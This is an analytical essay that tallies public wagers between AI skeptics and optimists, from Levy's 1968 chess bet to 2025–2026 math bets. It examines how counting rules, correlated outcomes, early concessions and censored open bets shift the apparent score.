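Twelve bets on AI between identifiable opponents have ended or have an almost certain winner. Optimists won seven and skeptics won five. The table lists them in the order they were made, along with two entries that fail the entry rule and are not counted. A single sum in the table means either that each side staked that amount or that the bettors' accounts mention only one figure.

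| Made | Skeptic v. optimist | Field | Stakes | Horizon | Winner | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Levy v. McCarthy, Michie, Papert and Kozdrowicki | Chess | £1,250 | 10 years | Skeptic | Settled, 1978 |
| 1974 | Levy v. CHAOS programmers | Chess endgame | $100 | 1 year | Skeptic | Settled, 1975 |
| 1977 | Levy v. Arlazarov | Chess endgame | Scotch v. vodka | Not known | Optimist | Settled, about 1978 |
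| 1979 | Levy v. McCracken | Chess | $1,000 | 5 years | Skeptic | Settled, 1984 |
| 1997 | Tromp v. Cook | Go | $1,000 | About 14 years | Skeptic | Settled, 2010 |
| 2010 | Lee v. Avent | Driverless cars | $500 | 16 years | Skeptic | Near-settled, 2026 |
| 2016 | Unnamed opponents v. Christiano | Driverless cars | Even odds | 7 years | Skeptics | Not counted: opponents unnamed |
| 2022 | Christiano v. Yudkowsky | Math olympiad | None | 4 years | Optimist | Not counted: no stake |
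| 2022 | Barnett and Besiroglu v. Tomás B. | Seven milestones | $500 | 4 years | Optimist | Conceded, 2023 |
| 2022 | Barnett and Besiroglu v. Helm-Burger | Seven milestones | $500 v. $1,500 | 8 years | Optimist | Conceded, 2023 |
| 2022 | Vitor v. Alexander | Images | $100 | 3 years | Optimist | Settled, 2025 |
| 2023 | Caplan v. Barnett | Exams | $500 | 6 years | Optimist | Near-settled, 2023 |
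| 2023 | Vassar v. azsantosk | Math olympiad | $500 | About 3 years | Optimist | Near-settled, 2025 |
| 2025 | Litt v. Besiroglu | Math research | $750 v. $250 | 5 years | Optimist | Conceded, 2026 |

A strict count would exclude Levy's bet with Arlazarov, because it has no known deadline, and might also exclude the CHAOS bet, because the programmers never tried to win. Without these two older bets, the optimists would be ahead by six to four.

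A bet about the video game StarCraft is too unclear to include. In January 2017 the blogger Nintil bet Miles Brundage $100 that no program would beat professional players in 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar then beat two of them, but Nintil's *A list of all my bets* still lists the bet as "unclear". The program may have won by entering commands faster than its opponents could, and the bettors had assumed without saying so that the match would be fair in this respect. The literal wording favors Brundage, and counting the bet would give the optimists an eighth win.

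### How the total changes with the rules

Someone who counts only the best-known cases could easily get a more lopsided total. The skeptics would have two wins, from the 1968 chess bet and Tromp's Go match. The optimists would have six, with one each from the image bet, the 2022 offer, Caplan's exams and Litt's bet, and two from the olympiad gold medal, because Yudkowsky and azsantosk both took the optimist's side on it.

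This list leaves out Lee's car bet and three of Levy's chess bets. It includes Yudkowsky's forecast, although nobody staked money on it. The total is 5–2 without that forecast, and 3–2 if the two near-settled bets are also excluded.

The full table is just as sensitive to the rules:

| Counting rule | Optimists | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve counted entries | 7 | 5 |
| Adding the two uncounted entries | 8 | 6 |
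| Treating the 2022 offer as one bet | 6 | 5 |
| Leaving out near-settled bets | 5 | 4 |
| Leaving out near-settled and conceded bets | 2 | 4 |

The strictest rule, which excludes bets conceded before their deadlines, puts skeptics ahead because every concession came from a skeptic. The rule is probably too strict, since people rarely concede a bet early unless they are sure they will lose. But any claim that optimists are ahead should mention that their lead depends on counting these early concessions.

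The optimists have also won less money. If the near-settled bets end as expected, the optimists will have won $2,850 and a case of Scotch, and the skeptics $2,600 plus £1,250, including £250 that Kozdrowicki apparently never paid. Adjusting for inflation widens the skeptics' lead, since most of their winnings date from 1984 or earlier. These totals are weak evidence of who understood AI better, because Levy happened to bet large sums and Alexander a small one.

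### Field and period

The results changed sharply over time, which the total doesn't show. Skeptics won four of the five bets that ended by 2010, and optimists won six of the seven that ended or became clear from 2023 on. If we assigned the seven optimist wins to the twelve bets at random, the early group would get at most one of them only 4.5% of the time. This pattern is more striking than the total, but we tested it after seeing it.

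It is hard to say what caused the change, because the subjects changed as well:

| Field | Ended by 2010 | Ended or clear from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Skeptics 4, optimists 1 | None |
| Language, images, exams and mathematics | None | Optimists 6 |
| Driverless cars | None | Skeptics 1 |

Skeptics may have done well early on because computers were slow, or because people underestimated how long it takes to master a board game. We can't tell which from these bets, because nobody in the table bet on mathematics in the 1980s or on a board game in the 2020s. The StarCraft bet was about a game and came from the later period, so it would have helped if its result had been clear.

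Only the bets on driverless cars let us compare skeptics' wins and losses within one period. Lee's win became clear in 2026, a few months after Litt conceded. Christiano lost his car bets in July 2023, between Barnett's concession and Besiroglu's. So skeptics were still winning bets on cars while they were losing bets on other AI capabilities. But this comparison rests on only one counted bet, Lee's, and on Christiano's losses to unnamed people. Christiano, who lost on cars as an optimist and later on the olympiad as a skeptic, wrote in *Self-driving car bets* that his many predictions about AI over seven years had missed in both directions at a similar rate.

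### Testing the count against a coin

If each bet were a fair coin toss, the eight bets could come out in 256 ways. Optimists would win exactly six bets in 28 of those ways, seven bets in 8 and all eight bets in 1. They would therefore do at least as well as six to two in 37 of the 256 ways, or about 14% of the time. By convention, researchers start to doubt that a result is luck when this probability falls below 5%.

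The full table is even easier to explain by luck. Optimists would win seven or more of twelve tosses 39% of the time.

Someone who chooses which bets to test after seeing the results can usually find an impressive figure. A supporter of the optimists could count only the recent bets, since they concern the kind of AI we now have. Optimists won six of those seven, and the chance of getting at least six heads in seven coin tosses is 6%. Leaving out the car bet makes it six out of six, which has a chance of 1.6%. A skeptic could similarly point out that skeptics won both of the first two bets.

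A coin flip is also the wrong comparison for bets at uneven odds. If the odds were fair, each optimist's chance of winning was his break-even probability, which was 75% for Helm-Burger and 25% for Besiroglu against Litt. The other ten bets were at even or unstated odds, so 50% is the natural assumption. That gives 10 × 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 6 expected optimist wins, the same as with coin flips. The chance of seven or more falls only from 38.7% to 38.5%, because Besiroglu's surprising win and Helm-Burger's unsurprising one offset each other.

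The adjustment matters more for the best-known eight, if we treat the 2022 offer as an even-odds bet. Using Litt's real odds lowers the chance of six or more optimist wins from 14% to 10%. The olympiad forecast has no odds, but in the play-money version from *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky risks 37 units to win 333, so he would break even with a 10% chance of winning. Using that figure too lowers the chance of six or more optimist wins to 5%.

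That 5% comes from a short list of famous cases and depends on an imaginary wager. Both it and the 1.6% for the six recent wins are calculated as if the results were independent, which they were not.

### One cause behind many results

The outcomes of the recent bets were linked, unlike those of separate coin tosses, because the rapid progress of large general-purpose models strongly influenced them. GPT-4 got an A on Caplan's exam and prompted Barnett to concede in the same month. The 2025 olympiad result decided azsantosk's bet and Yudkowsky's forecast, and it would have completed the terms of both 2022 bets if the skeptics hadn't already conceded.

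The results might have been less closely linked. In 2023 some readers of azsantosk's post thought a machine could become extremely good at mathematics but remain incompetent at most other things, much as the Go program AlphaGo Zero could play only board games. An olympiad medal for such a program would have been little evidence of how well AI could handle exams or pictures. But *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that, according to OpenAI, its winning model used only general-purpose techniques.

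Many of the bets also share participants. Levy, Barnett or Besiroglu took part in eight of the twelve. If Barnett and Besiroglu misjudged their list of milestones, that one mistake lost them two entries in the table.

Statisticians measure this kind of overlap with a correlation *r*, which is 0 for unrelated results and 1 for results that always agree. For two bets at even odds, a correlation of 0.5 means that the same side wins both 75% of the time, compared with 50% if the bets were unrelated.

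A set of *n* correlated bets carries as much information as a smaller number, *m*, of independent bets. If each result has variance *v*, the average of *m* independent results has variance *v*/*m*. When every pair of results has correlation *r*, the average of *n* results has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. These variances are equal when *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Eight bets with a correlation of 0.5 therefore carry as much information as 8/4.5, or about 1.8, independent bets.

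| Correlation | 8 bets are worth | 12 bets are worth | 100 bets are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows that more bets of the same kind soon add little evidence. Any number of bets with correlation *r* provides at most as much evidence as 1/*r* independent bets, which is 2 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5 at 0.2. Christiano's dozen car bets, nearly all on the same question, are close to the case in the bottom row.

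Nobody has measured the correlation among the AI bets, and there are too few to measure it well. Two bets on the same olympiad should be more correlated than a bet on a chess match in 1978 and one on an exam in 2023, so it is more reasonable to assume a correlation of 0.5 within each period and zero between periods than to use the same figure for every pair. The five early bets are then worth 1.7 independent ones and the seven later bets 1.75, for a total of about 3.4. With so little data, even winning every bet would not prove much, because optimists would win three out of three coin tosses 12.5% of the time and four out of four about 6% of the time.

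Optimists can fairly object that the common cause, rapid improvement in the models, was what people were arguing about. Vitor thought that pictures with the right relations between objects might require something close to human intelligence, and Caplan thought the enthusiasm for AI looked like "mass hysteria". Alexander and Barnett expected the models to keep improving quickly, and they did. The optimists were right about something important, and the correlation between the bets doesn't change that, but it does mean the six wins count as roughly one or two independent successes.

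### How many bets it takes to show skill

Counting each side's wins also can't show which individuals are good at forecasting AI, because nobody has made enough bets. A forecaster who wins 60% of her bets at even odds would make a steady profit, but over a short run her record would look much like a guesser's.

To tell them apart, we have to choose how often we are willing to be wrong. Suppose we accept a 5% chance of mistaking a guesser for a skilled forecaster, and want an 80% chance of recognizing the skilled one. The standard approximation for the number of independent bets is:

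*n* = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.49) / 0.1)² ≈ 150

On the normal curve, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% and 0.842 to the 80%. The standard deviation of a single result is 0.5 for the guesser and 0.49 for the forecaster, and 0.1 is the difference between their success rates. The forecaster would have to win at least 86 of 150 bets, which a guesser does about 4% of the time.

Greater skill takes far fewer bets to detect. A forecaster who wins 70% of the time needs about 40, and one who wins 80% needs fewer than 20. But Levy, who has the most bets in the table, has only four. He won three, and a guesser would win at least three out of four 31% of the time. Barnett and Besiroglu each won one bet and lost two.

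Betting more often on AI wouldn't solve the problem, since the 150 bets have to be independent. If every pair of bets had a correlation of even 0.2, no number of them would provide more evidence than five independent bets. A forecaster would need bets that depend on different causes, and most of those would have to be about something other than AI.

### Caplan's record on other subjects

In April 2023 Bryan Caplan told The Guardian that 23 of his bets had come due and that he had won them all (Barnett counted 24). Luck alone can't explain this, because someone guessing on even-odds bets has only a 3% chance of winning five in a row and a 1 in 8.4 million chance of winning 23.

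After winning 20 out of 20 bets, Caplan (2020) argued that one win may be luck but that somebody with such a record "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment". He compared a single bet to a tennis match and a betting record to a ranking. The question for the AI tally is whether that judgment should have made people trust him about AI.

The coin comparison greatly exaggerates how hard Caplan's bets were. The economist Scott Sumner, who called the record extraordinary on Econlib (2020), said he would have expected Caplan to win about 16 of the 20 because he took the more sensible side. If each bet had an 80% chance of success, the chance of winning all 20 was about 1 in 87, which is still impressive but far from one in a million. If each had a 90% chance, the chance of winning all 20 was 12%.

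The odds varied too. Caplan (2016) begins his inventory with a bet that Ron Paul would not be the next US president, in which he staked $200 to win $1. He needed a 99.5% chance of winning to break even, so this win is almost no evidence of skill. At the other extreme, he reported winning a bet against Hillary Clinton at 2:1 in his favor, where he needed only a 33% chance to break even.

Some of his wins were also close. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left one month after the deadline. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, calls this lucky but notes that 21 wins out of 23 would still have been impressive. It attributes his success to good judgment about which bets to take.

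Caplan's bets weren't all independent, either. Sumner thought Caplan had won his bets on inflation and unemployment mostly because he had the right model of the economy. If Sumner was right, those wins show real skill, but several of them are evidence of the same piece of knowledge. Caplan did count a bet only once when he had made it with several people, as a reader of his 2020 post noticed.

A reader on Econlib (2017) raised a more basic problem when Caplan had won 14 out of 14 bets. The reader wrote that fourteen wins on one subject would be much more impressive than one win on each of fourteen subjects, because people specialize. To use Caplan's own comparison, a tennis ranking predicts who will win at tennis, but his record looks more like single victories in many different sports.

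The objection is too strong, because the bets did have something in common. Caplan credits his wins to "numeracy and normalcy" in *Why I Think I Win My Bets*. He looks at the numbers and bets against people who say this time is different. A bet he made in 2011 with the economist David Henderson is typical. In 2009, 29.6% of Americans aged 18 to 24 were enrolled in four-year colleges, and Henderson expected the share to fall substantially. Caplan would win $100 if it was still at least 26.7% in 2019. Henderson (2022) reports that it had risen to 30.4%. One of his readers concluded that it pays to bet on the status quo whenever someone offers even odds.

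So Caplan had shown that he was good at applying one rule to many subjects. His success would carry over to AI only if the rule worked there too. He applied it in the same way, reasoning that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise. Before GPT-4 came out, a reader of his announcement pointed out the rule's weakness, writing that someone who always predicts "no" will be right more than 95% of the time but will miss every technology that transforms the world.

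The rule also leaves open what counts as normal. When gasoline was expensive in 2008, Caplan bet that it would become much cheaper within ten years. One of Sumner's readers recalled his reasoning that prices had always returned to a slowly rising trend after a spike. In that case, the trend and the status quo supported the same prediction. In AI the trend was steep, so expecting it to continue should have meant expecting much better models. Caplan's other likely loss, a bet on global temperatures, fits this explanation because temperatures have also been rising. Readers of his 2020 post and of the post on Gelman's blog picked it as the bet that would probably end his streak. Two cases are too few to establish the point, but they suggest that his method works better against sudden alarms than against steady change.

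The exam bet hardly damages Caplan's record. One loss in 24 is about 4%, close to the 5% of exceptions his rule allows, although his earlier bets were mostly about politics and economics. After GPT-4 got an A, he called it "the exception that proves the rule". But a rule that is right 95% of the time doesn't help anyone recognize the other 5%, which is what people deciding whom to trust about AI in January 2023 needed to do.

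## Why optimists' wins are recorded first

Leaving open bets out of the seven-to-five total favors the optimists. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, for example, William MacAskill could win well before the end of 2033, but Benjamin Moll can't win until then. Caplan has to wait until the end of 2044 to beat Holden Karnofsky.

In a bet that AI will do something by a deadline, the optimist wins as soon as AI does it, but the skeptic can't win until the deadline passes. Someone who counts results while some bets are still open will therefore tend to overestimate how often optimists win, even if the two sides are equally good at forecasting. Statisticians call an open bet a censored observation, because we know only that the event hasn't happened yet.

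Whoever bets that something will happen has the advantage of being able to win early, whatever they think of AI. In the wager between Remmelt and Abramovitch, that was Remmelt, who bet on a crash in the AI market.

A few bets depend on what is true on a single day, so in theory neither side can win early. Ryan Avent could not have won his bet with Tim Lee before his daughter's 16th birthday. Scott Alexander's image bet also had a fixed test date in June 2025, but he claimed victory in 2022. AI rarely loses an ability it has gained, so people tend to treat such a bet as over once a model seems to pass.

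### How large the bias can be

Suppose AI has the same chance of reaching the stated ability in each year of a bet, if it has not done so already. If this happens at a rate of *k* per year, the probability that the optimist has won by the time the bet is *a* years old is 1 − e^(−*ka*). The skeptic can win only at the deadline, *T* years after the start, and does so with probability e^(−*kT*). If each side is equally likely to win a ten-year bet, e^(−10*k*) is 1/2, so *k* is 0.069, or about a 7% chance each year.

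Suppose people make one such bet at the start of each year for 15 years, and someone counts the results at the end of year 15. Six bets have reached their deadlines, and on average they split 3–3. The other nine are between one and nine years old. The chance that optimists have already won ranges from 7% for the newest to 46% for the oldest, and the chances for all nine add up to 2.5 expected wins. The expected score is then 5.5 to 3, or 65% for the optimists. About 6.5 bets are still open, and skeptics will win 4.5 of them on average, so the expected final score is 7.5 each.

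The bias is largest when betting on a subject is new. If people keep making one bet a year, the expected results are:

| Counted at the end of | Optimist wins | Skeptic wins | Optimists' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 100% |
| Year 10 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 86% |
| Year 15 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 65% |
| Year 20 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 59% |
| Year 30 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 55% |

At the end of year 15, even skeptics who would eventually win 64% of their bets would only look equal to the optimists. The bias would be smaller if the yearly chance of success rose over time, because more of the optimists' wins would come near the deadline.

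The timing also affects which odds are fair. Suppose two people agree that the ten-year bet is 50–50, each stakes $100, and the loser pays when the bet ends. At 5% interest, the optimist's expected winnings are worth $41 today and his expected losses are worth only $31, because he tends to collect early and pay late. To make the bet fair, he would have to stake about $130 against the skeptic's $100.

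Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove a similar result for forecasters who earn a score as soon as an event occurs. Those who care more about early rewards than late ones do best by overstating the chance that the event will happen soon. Data from a forecasting tournament suggest that real forecasters do this.

### The same bias in forecasting data

Perfect forecasts can look wrong if someone checks them too early. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. When he checked the forecasts before all the deadlines had passed, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had predicted. This apparent error disappeared once every deadline had passed.

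Lehmann then looked at 2,018 questions that Metaculus had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after that month, but including them raised the rate at which events happened relative to the forecasts by about 1.5 percentage points. The AI tally is much more exposed to this problem, because three of its twelve bets have deadlines in 2029 or 2030.

Including open questions can reverse a conclusion about AI. In *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, Dillon looked at 41 questions about when an AI milestone would occur. Seven milestones had occurred, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. Those seven alone suggest that forecasters underestimated AI progress. But Dillon also counted the open questions and found that forecasters had given 11 of the 41 milestones at least a 25% chance of occurring by the time of the analysis. Their forecasts implied that roughly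 seven of those 11 would occur, and only four did. The sample is small, and one of the open questions perhaps should have counted as a yes, but forecasters don't seem to have underestimated AI progress.

### Two ways to correct a count

The simplest remedy is to count a bet only once its original deadline has passed, even if it ended early. This removes the head start, but it can mean a long wait. Lehmann gives the example of 30-year earthquake forecasts for California from 2008, which nobody can fully check until 2038.

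The other remedy is to use methods from medicine, where researchers often need an answer before they know what happened to every patient. For instance, *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* estimated the fatality rate while some patients were still ill and treated their unknown outcomes as censored.

The best-known of these methods is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Suppose there are five ten-year bets. AI succeeds in one after two years and in another after six. Two more are still open after four and eight years, and the fifth reached its deadline without success. If we count only the settled bets, the optimists have won two out of three, or 67%.

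The Kaplan–Meier method uses the open bets too. When AI succeeded in one bet at age two, all five bets had lasted that long, and four continued. When it succeeded in another at age six, only three were known to have lasted that long, and two continued. The estimated chance that a bet reaches its deadline without an AI success is therefore 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%, which leaves the optimist with a 47% chance of winning.

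This uses more of the data but requires stronger assumptions. One is that the bets are similar enough to pool, so that a chess bet in its sixth year is evidence about a mathematics bet that has lasted only two. Lehmann points out that forecasts often concern unrelated events, whereas medical studies follow a population of patients.

Another assumption is that whether a bet drops out of view is unrelated to its outcome. Barrajón and Barrajón (2020) found in *Effect of right censoring bias on survival analysis* that losing track of patients can make a cancer treatment look better than it is. Something similar would happen if skeptics who were about to lose stopped answering questions and a compiler recorded their bets as open. Recording Daniel Litt's concession as "still open in August 2026" would be the same mistake, but recording it as an AI success on that date would be too early.

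Bettors could avoid much of this by agreeing at the start to check predictions before the final deadline. Lehmann recommends collecting a probability for each year, since people can then check the early years without waiting for the rest. Barnett and Besiroglu offered another option in 2022, a series of two-year contracts that would run until the final deadline. If each contract paid out when it ended, a skeptic could start winning after two years.

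### The record with only expired deadlines

Three of the twelve counted bets have deadlines still to come: Litt's bet with Besiroglu, Caplan's with Barnett, and the 2030 version of the 2022 offer. Optimists have won or nearly won all three. If these three are excluded, the 2026 version of the offer and the image bet still count. So does azsantosk's olympiad bet. Its deadline, "by 2026", could mean the start or the end of the year, but the 2026 olympiad is already over. The deadline in Levy's bet with Arlazarov is unknown but must have passed decades ago.

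| Optimist wins–skeptic wins | All | Deadline passed |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve counted bets | 7–5 | 4–5 |
| With the two uncounted entries | 8–6 | 5–6 |
| Counted bets that ended or became clear from 2023 on | 6–1 | 3–1 |
| Best-known eight | 6–2 | 4–2 |

The optimists' overall lead disappears. They are still ahead among the best-known cases, but if each case were decided by a fair coin flip, they would win at least four out of six 34% of the time, compared with 14% for at least six out of eight.

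The rule could only have hurt the optimists here, because a skeptic can't win before the deadline unless the optimist concedes, and no optimist in the table did. It also discards good evidence, since Litt has almost certainly lost his bet but the recount treats the outcome as completely unknown.

A compiler who wants to keep such results can add an estimate for the bets that are still open. Five open propositions about AI have appeared so far: Brundage's ten tasks, Kurzweil's Turing test, Carmack's cars, the growth bet and Karnofsky's bet on the world economy. If the odds are fair, the optimists' chances are 91%, 50%, 50%, 20% and 17%. They would win 2.3 of the five on average, bringing the total to 9.3 wins for optimists and 7.7 for skeptics. That total depends heavily on Brundage's 91%, and forecasters gave him only 17% in January 2025. With their figure, the total is about 8.5 each.

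Forecasts on other subjects give some reason to favor the skeptics in long bets. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found that users of the forecasting sites Metaculus and PredictionBook overestimated the chance that events would happen, and that the error seemed larger when the events had more time to happen.

### The effect of early concessions

When skeptics concede early, their losses are recorded even sooner. In the 15-year example, suppose every skeptic who is going to lose concedes two years before the AI succeeds. The expected score at the end of year 15 changes from 5.5–3 to 6.3–3, and the optimists' share rises from 65% to 68%.

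Concessions had a larger effect on the actual bets, because AI met the terms of some of them late. The 2026 version of the 2022 offer ran for 45 months. By the reading given earlier, AI met its terms after 39 months, but Barnett had conceded after 11. Anyone counting in 2024 would have recorded an optimist win based entirely on the skeptics' judgment.

One objection is that an expert who gives up money by conceding a bet is usually right about having lost. Barnett seems to have been right about the 2026 version. In early 2025, Manifold traders gave the skeptics an 8% chance of winning that version and a 2% chance of winning the 2030 version. They also gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning his exam bet. If those figures were about right, counting the 2030 version and Caplan's bet as optimist wins would add fewer than 0.1 mistaken wins on average.

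But people can also be sure too soon. When Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the commentator Mark Steyn declared victory in his EU bet with Caplan, and several friends told Caplan to concede. In *I Win My EU Bet*, Caplan (2020) explains that he refused because he had put "officially withdraws" in the terms to cover this kind of delay between a vote and withdrawal. He won with a month to spare. Caplan's *Steyn on Our EU Bet* quotes Steyn as admitting that Caplan had won "fair and square".

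If Caplan had conceded in 2016, he would have been recorded as losing a bet that he went on to win under its terms. A mistaken concession like that permanently changes the result. When the person conceding is right that they will lose, conceding early changes only the date of the result, and the distortion disappears once the other bets reach their deadlines.

Even if every concession is correct, counting concessions can still favor the optimists, because losing optimists usually find out much later than losing skeptics. A skeptic can see a model come close to the target in the first year of a bet, while an optimist sees only that AI isn't there yet and may have years left. In the ten-year example, an optimist who decided to concede once his chance of winning fell below 10% would have to wait eight and a half years. Skeptics' losses could therefore be recorded first even if both sides followed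 the same honest rule about when to concede.

### When short deadlines favor skeptics

A sample with many short deadlines favors skeptics instead. If AI has a 7% chance of reaching an ability in any given year, a skeptic wins 93% of the one-year bets about it, even against an optimist who is right that AI has an even chance of reaching it within ten years.

Dillon's Metaculus data include 41 yes-or-no questions like this, about whether some AI development would happen by a certain date. Half of all the yes-or-no questions he studied lasted 77 days or less. Only 11 of the 41 developments happened, so a skeptic who always bet against them would have won 30–11. Forecasters had expected about 17 or 18 to happen, so they were probably somewhat too optimistic. But even if they had been exactly right, the skeptic would have won by about 23 to 18. The choice of questions therefore accounts for five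 or six of the skeptic's 19-bet lead, and the rest arose because fewer developments happened than forecasters had expected.

Counting only expired deadlines makes this problem worse, because it includes every short bet that has ended but leaves out many long ones. Suppose people make a one-year bet and a ten-year bet at the start of each year for 15 years, each on an ability with a 7% chance of being achieved in any given year. Once all 30 bets have ended, optimists will have won 28% of them on average. At the end of year 15, the expired-deadline rule includes all 15 short bets but only six long ones, and the optimists' share is 19%. A plain count of settled bets happens to give 28%, because the two biases almost cancel out.

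To avoid both biases, a compiler can choose bets by when people made them, and include only years from which every bet has reached its deadline. In this example, that leaves the 12 bets from the first six years, and the optimists' expected share is the correct 28%. But in the actual record, Kurzweil and Kapor's 2002 bet runs until 2029, so the sample would have to stop at 2001. That leaves only the five bets on chess and Go, which skeptics won 4–1.

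## Which bets get made, refused and publicized

Waiting for every deadline to pass removes the optimists' head start, but the tally still includes only disagreements that became bets and that somebody wrote about. Most arguments about AI never get that far. One side may decline to bet, the two may fail to agree on a test, or nobody may report the result. The tally is biased if any of these leaves out one side's wins more often than the other's.

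### Why a willing opponent is a warning

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a theorem that makes betting look odd. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. If their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge (each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on), they must be equal.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a related result, that when people trade only in the hope of a favorable bet, the other side's willingness to accept is evidence that the bet is bad. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

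Their example works for a bet on AI. Ann and Ben each stake a dollar on whether an AI will pass a test, and Ann wins if it does. A number from 1 to 5 gives a clue about the result, but neither of them can read it exactly.

| Clue | How likely the clue is | Ann's chance of winning | What Ann sees | What Ben sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
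| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the clue is 3. Ann sees "3 or 4" and gives herself a 67% chance of winning. Ben sees "2 or 3" and also gives himself 67%. They bet if neither thinks about why the other is willing to.

But Ben would refuse if he saw a 1. So if Ann saw "1 or 2" and Ben accepted, the clue would have to be 2, and she would have only a 25% chance of winning. She should refuse whenever she sees "1 or 2", and also when she sees a 5. By the same reasoning, Ben should refuse whenever he sees "4 or 5". Both would then accept only when the clue is 3, which gives each of them exactly a 50% chance of winning. Anyone who dislikes risk even slightly would turn that bet down.

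The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The simplest version, which *Learning and Belief Based Trade* summarizes, assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs. Milgrom and Stokey allow different starting beliefs, but only if people agree on how to interpret new evidence and have already made every trade that those beliefs justify. People who argue about AI have rarely made all those trades. Litt and Besiroglu could look at the same models and still expect different rates of progress, so both could bet rationally.

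A weaker form of the warning still applies, especially to someone who makes an open offer, because the readers most likely to accept are those who have spotted a mistake in it. Barnett wrote in his retrospective on the 2022 offer that he was surprised more people hadn't accepted, since anyone who knew the tests could have seen that he and Besiroglu were making poor predictions.

People who propose bets usually do well, judging by the few cases in which the proposer is clear. Levy in 1968, Tromp, Barnett against Caplan, and Besiroglu against Litt all proposed their bets and won or nearly won. Only the 2022 offer went against the people who made it.

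### Why people bet anyway

Overconfidence is one explanation for why people make these bets. Caplan and Barnett each thought that ChatGPT's D on an economics exam supported his own side. Someone that confident in his own interpretation will think anyone willing to bet against him is mistaken.

Other bettors care little about the money. Manheim mainly wanted his views on unemployment on the record and thought his odds were close to fair. One reader objected that onlookers learn more from a bet when both sides expect a large profit. Marcus and Brundage wrote that they meant their bet to contribute to public discussion, not to make money. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two people bet $256 for charity about flaws in the proof-checking language Lean and published their reasons with the terms.

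Publicity can be a bet's only purpose. In 2017 Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that the world would not end by 2030. Caplan paid first, because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended. Scott Sumner commented on Econlib (2017) that such a bet is just a loan, unless its purpose is to get two prominent intellectuals to go on record.

People who bet for these reasons need an audience, which helps explain why so many recent bettors write blogs. The record therefore covers a small and unusually public group, though this doesn't obviously favor skeptics or optimists.

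### What people can agree to bet on

A skeptic's claim that AI can't do a specific task is easy to turn into a bet. In April 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin claimed that GPTs, the type of model behind ChatGPT, couldn't solve a simple puzzle that involves swapping and deleting symbols. In *A::B Prompting Challenge*, he offered $10,000 to anyone who could write instructions that got an existing model to solve at least 90% of random 12-symbol puzzles. Someone won the prize within days.

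Taelin's prize wasn't a bet, so it falls outside the tally, but it shows why skeptics' claims are easy to test. A short program could check the answers, and the task was close to what AI could already do. Taelin's first example had seven symbols, and he admitted that models could solve puzzles of that length. He chose 12 symbols for the prize partly so that a solution might be possible.

Disagreements about general intelligence are much harder to turn into bets. When Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a disagreement they could test, Yudkowsky named several things he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but he couldn't find satisfying terms because Yudkowsky might not be able to win until just before the end of the world.

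Christiano and Yudkowsky settled for a bet on the olympiad. Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that many other questions bore more directly on their argument, but the two couldn't find a clear disagreement on any of them. Barnett had similar trouble in 2022 and told his critics that good concrete bets about AI timelines were "really damn hard" to come up with.

This filter could produce the optimists' lead on its own. Suppose half of all disagreements are about narrow tasks, where optimists are right 70% of the time, and half are about sweeping claims, where they are right 10% of the time. Optimists are then right in 40% of disagreements. But if nine in ten of the narrow disagreements become bets and only one in ten of the sweeping ones do, optimists win 64% of the bets, more than the 58% (seven of twelve) they have actually won. Even six wins out of seven since 2023 would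 not be surprising, since someone with a 70% chance of winning each of seven independent bets wins at least six about a third of the time.

The skeptics would still have made a mistake. If a task is nearly within AI's reach, a skeptic can refuse to bet at even odds or ask for better ones. Skeptics who lose 70% of their even-odds bets have misjudged how close the tasks were. But because of the filter, we can only conclude that they were wrong about those particular tasks rather than about AI in general.

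Some offers also involved tasks that AI was not close to doing. When Barnett and Besiroglu made theirs, no AI was near an olympiad gold medal or the required score on MATH.

### Offers that nobody accepted

The largest documented offers on AI all went to Elon Musk. In May 2022 Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus replied with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, and offered to bet $100,000. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) gives the terms. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of five things. Four of them, involving films, novels, bug-free code and mathematical proofs, closely resemble tasks in Marcus's later bet with Brundage. The fifth was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

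The writer Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and other experts soon raised the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the foundation behind Long Bets, offered to host the bet. Musk didn't respond.

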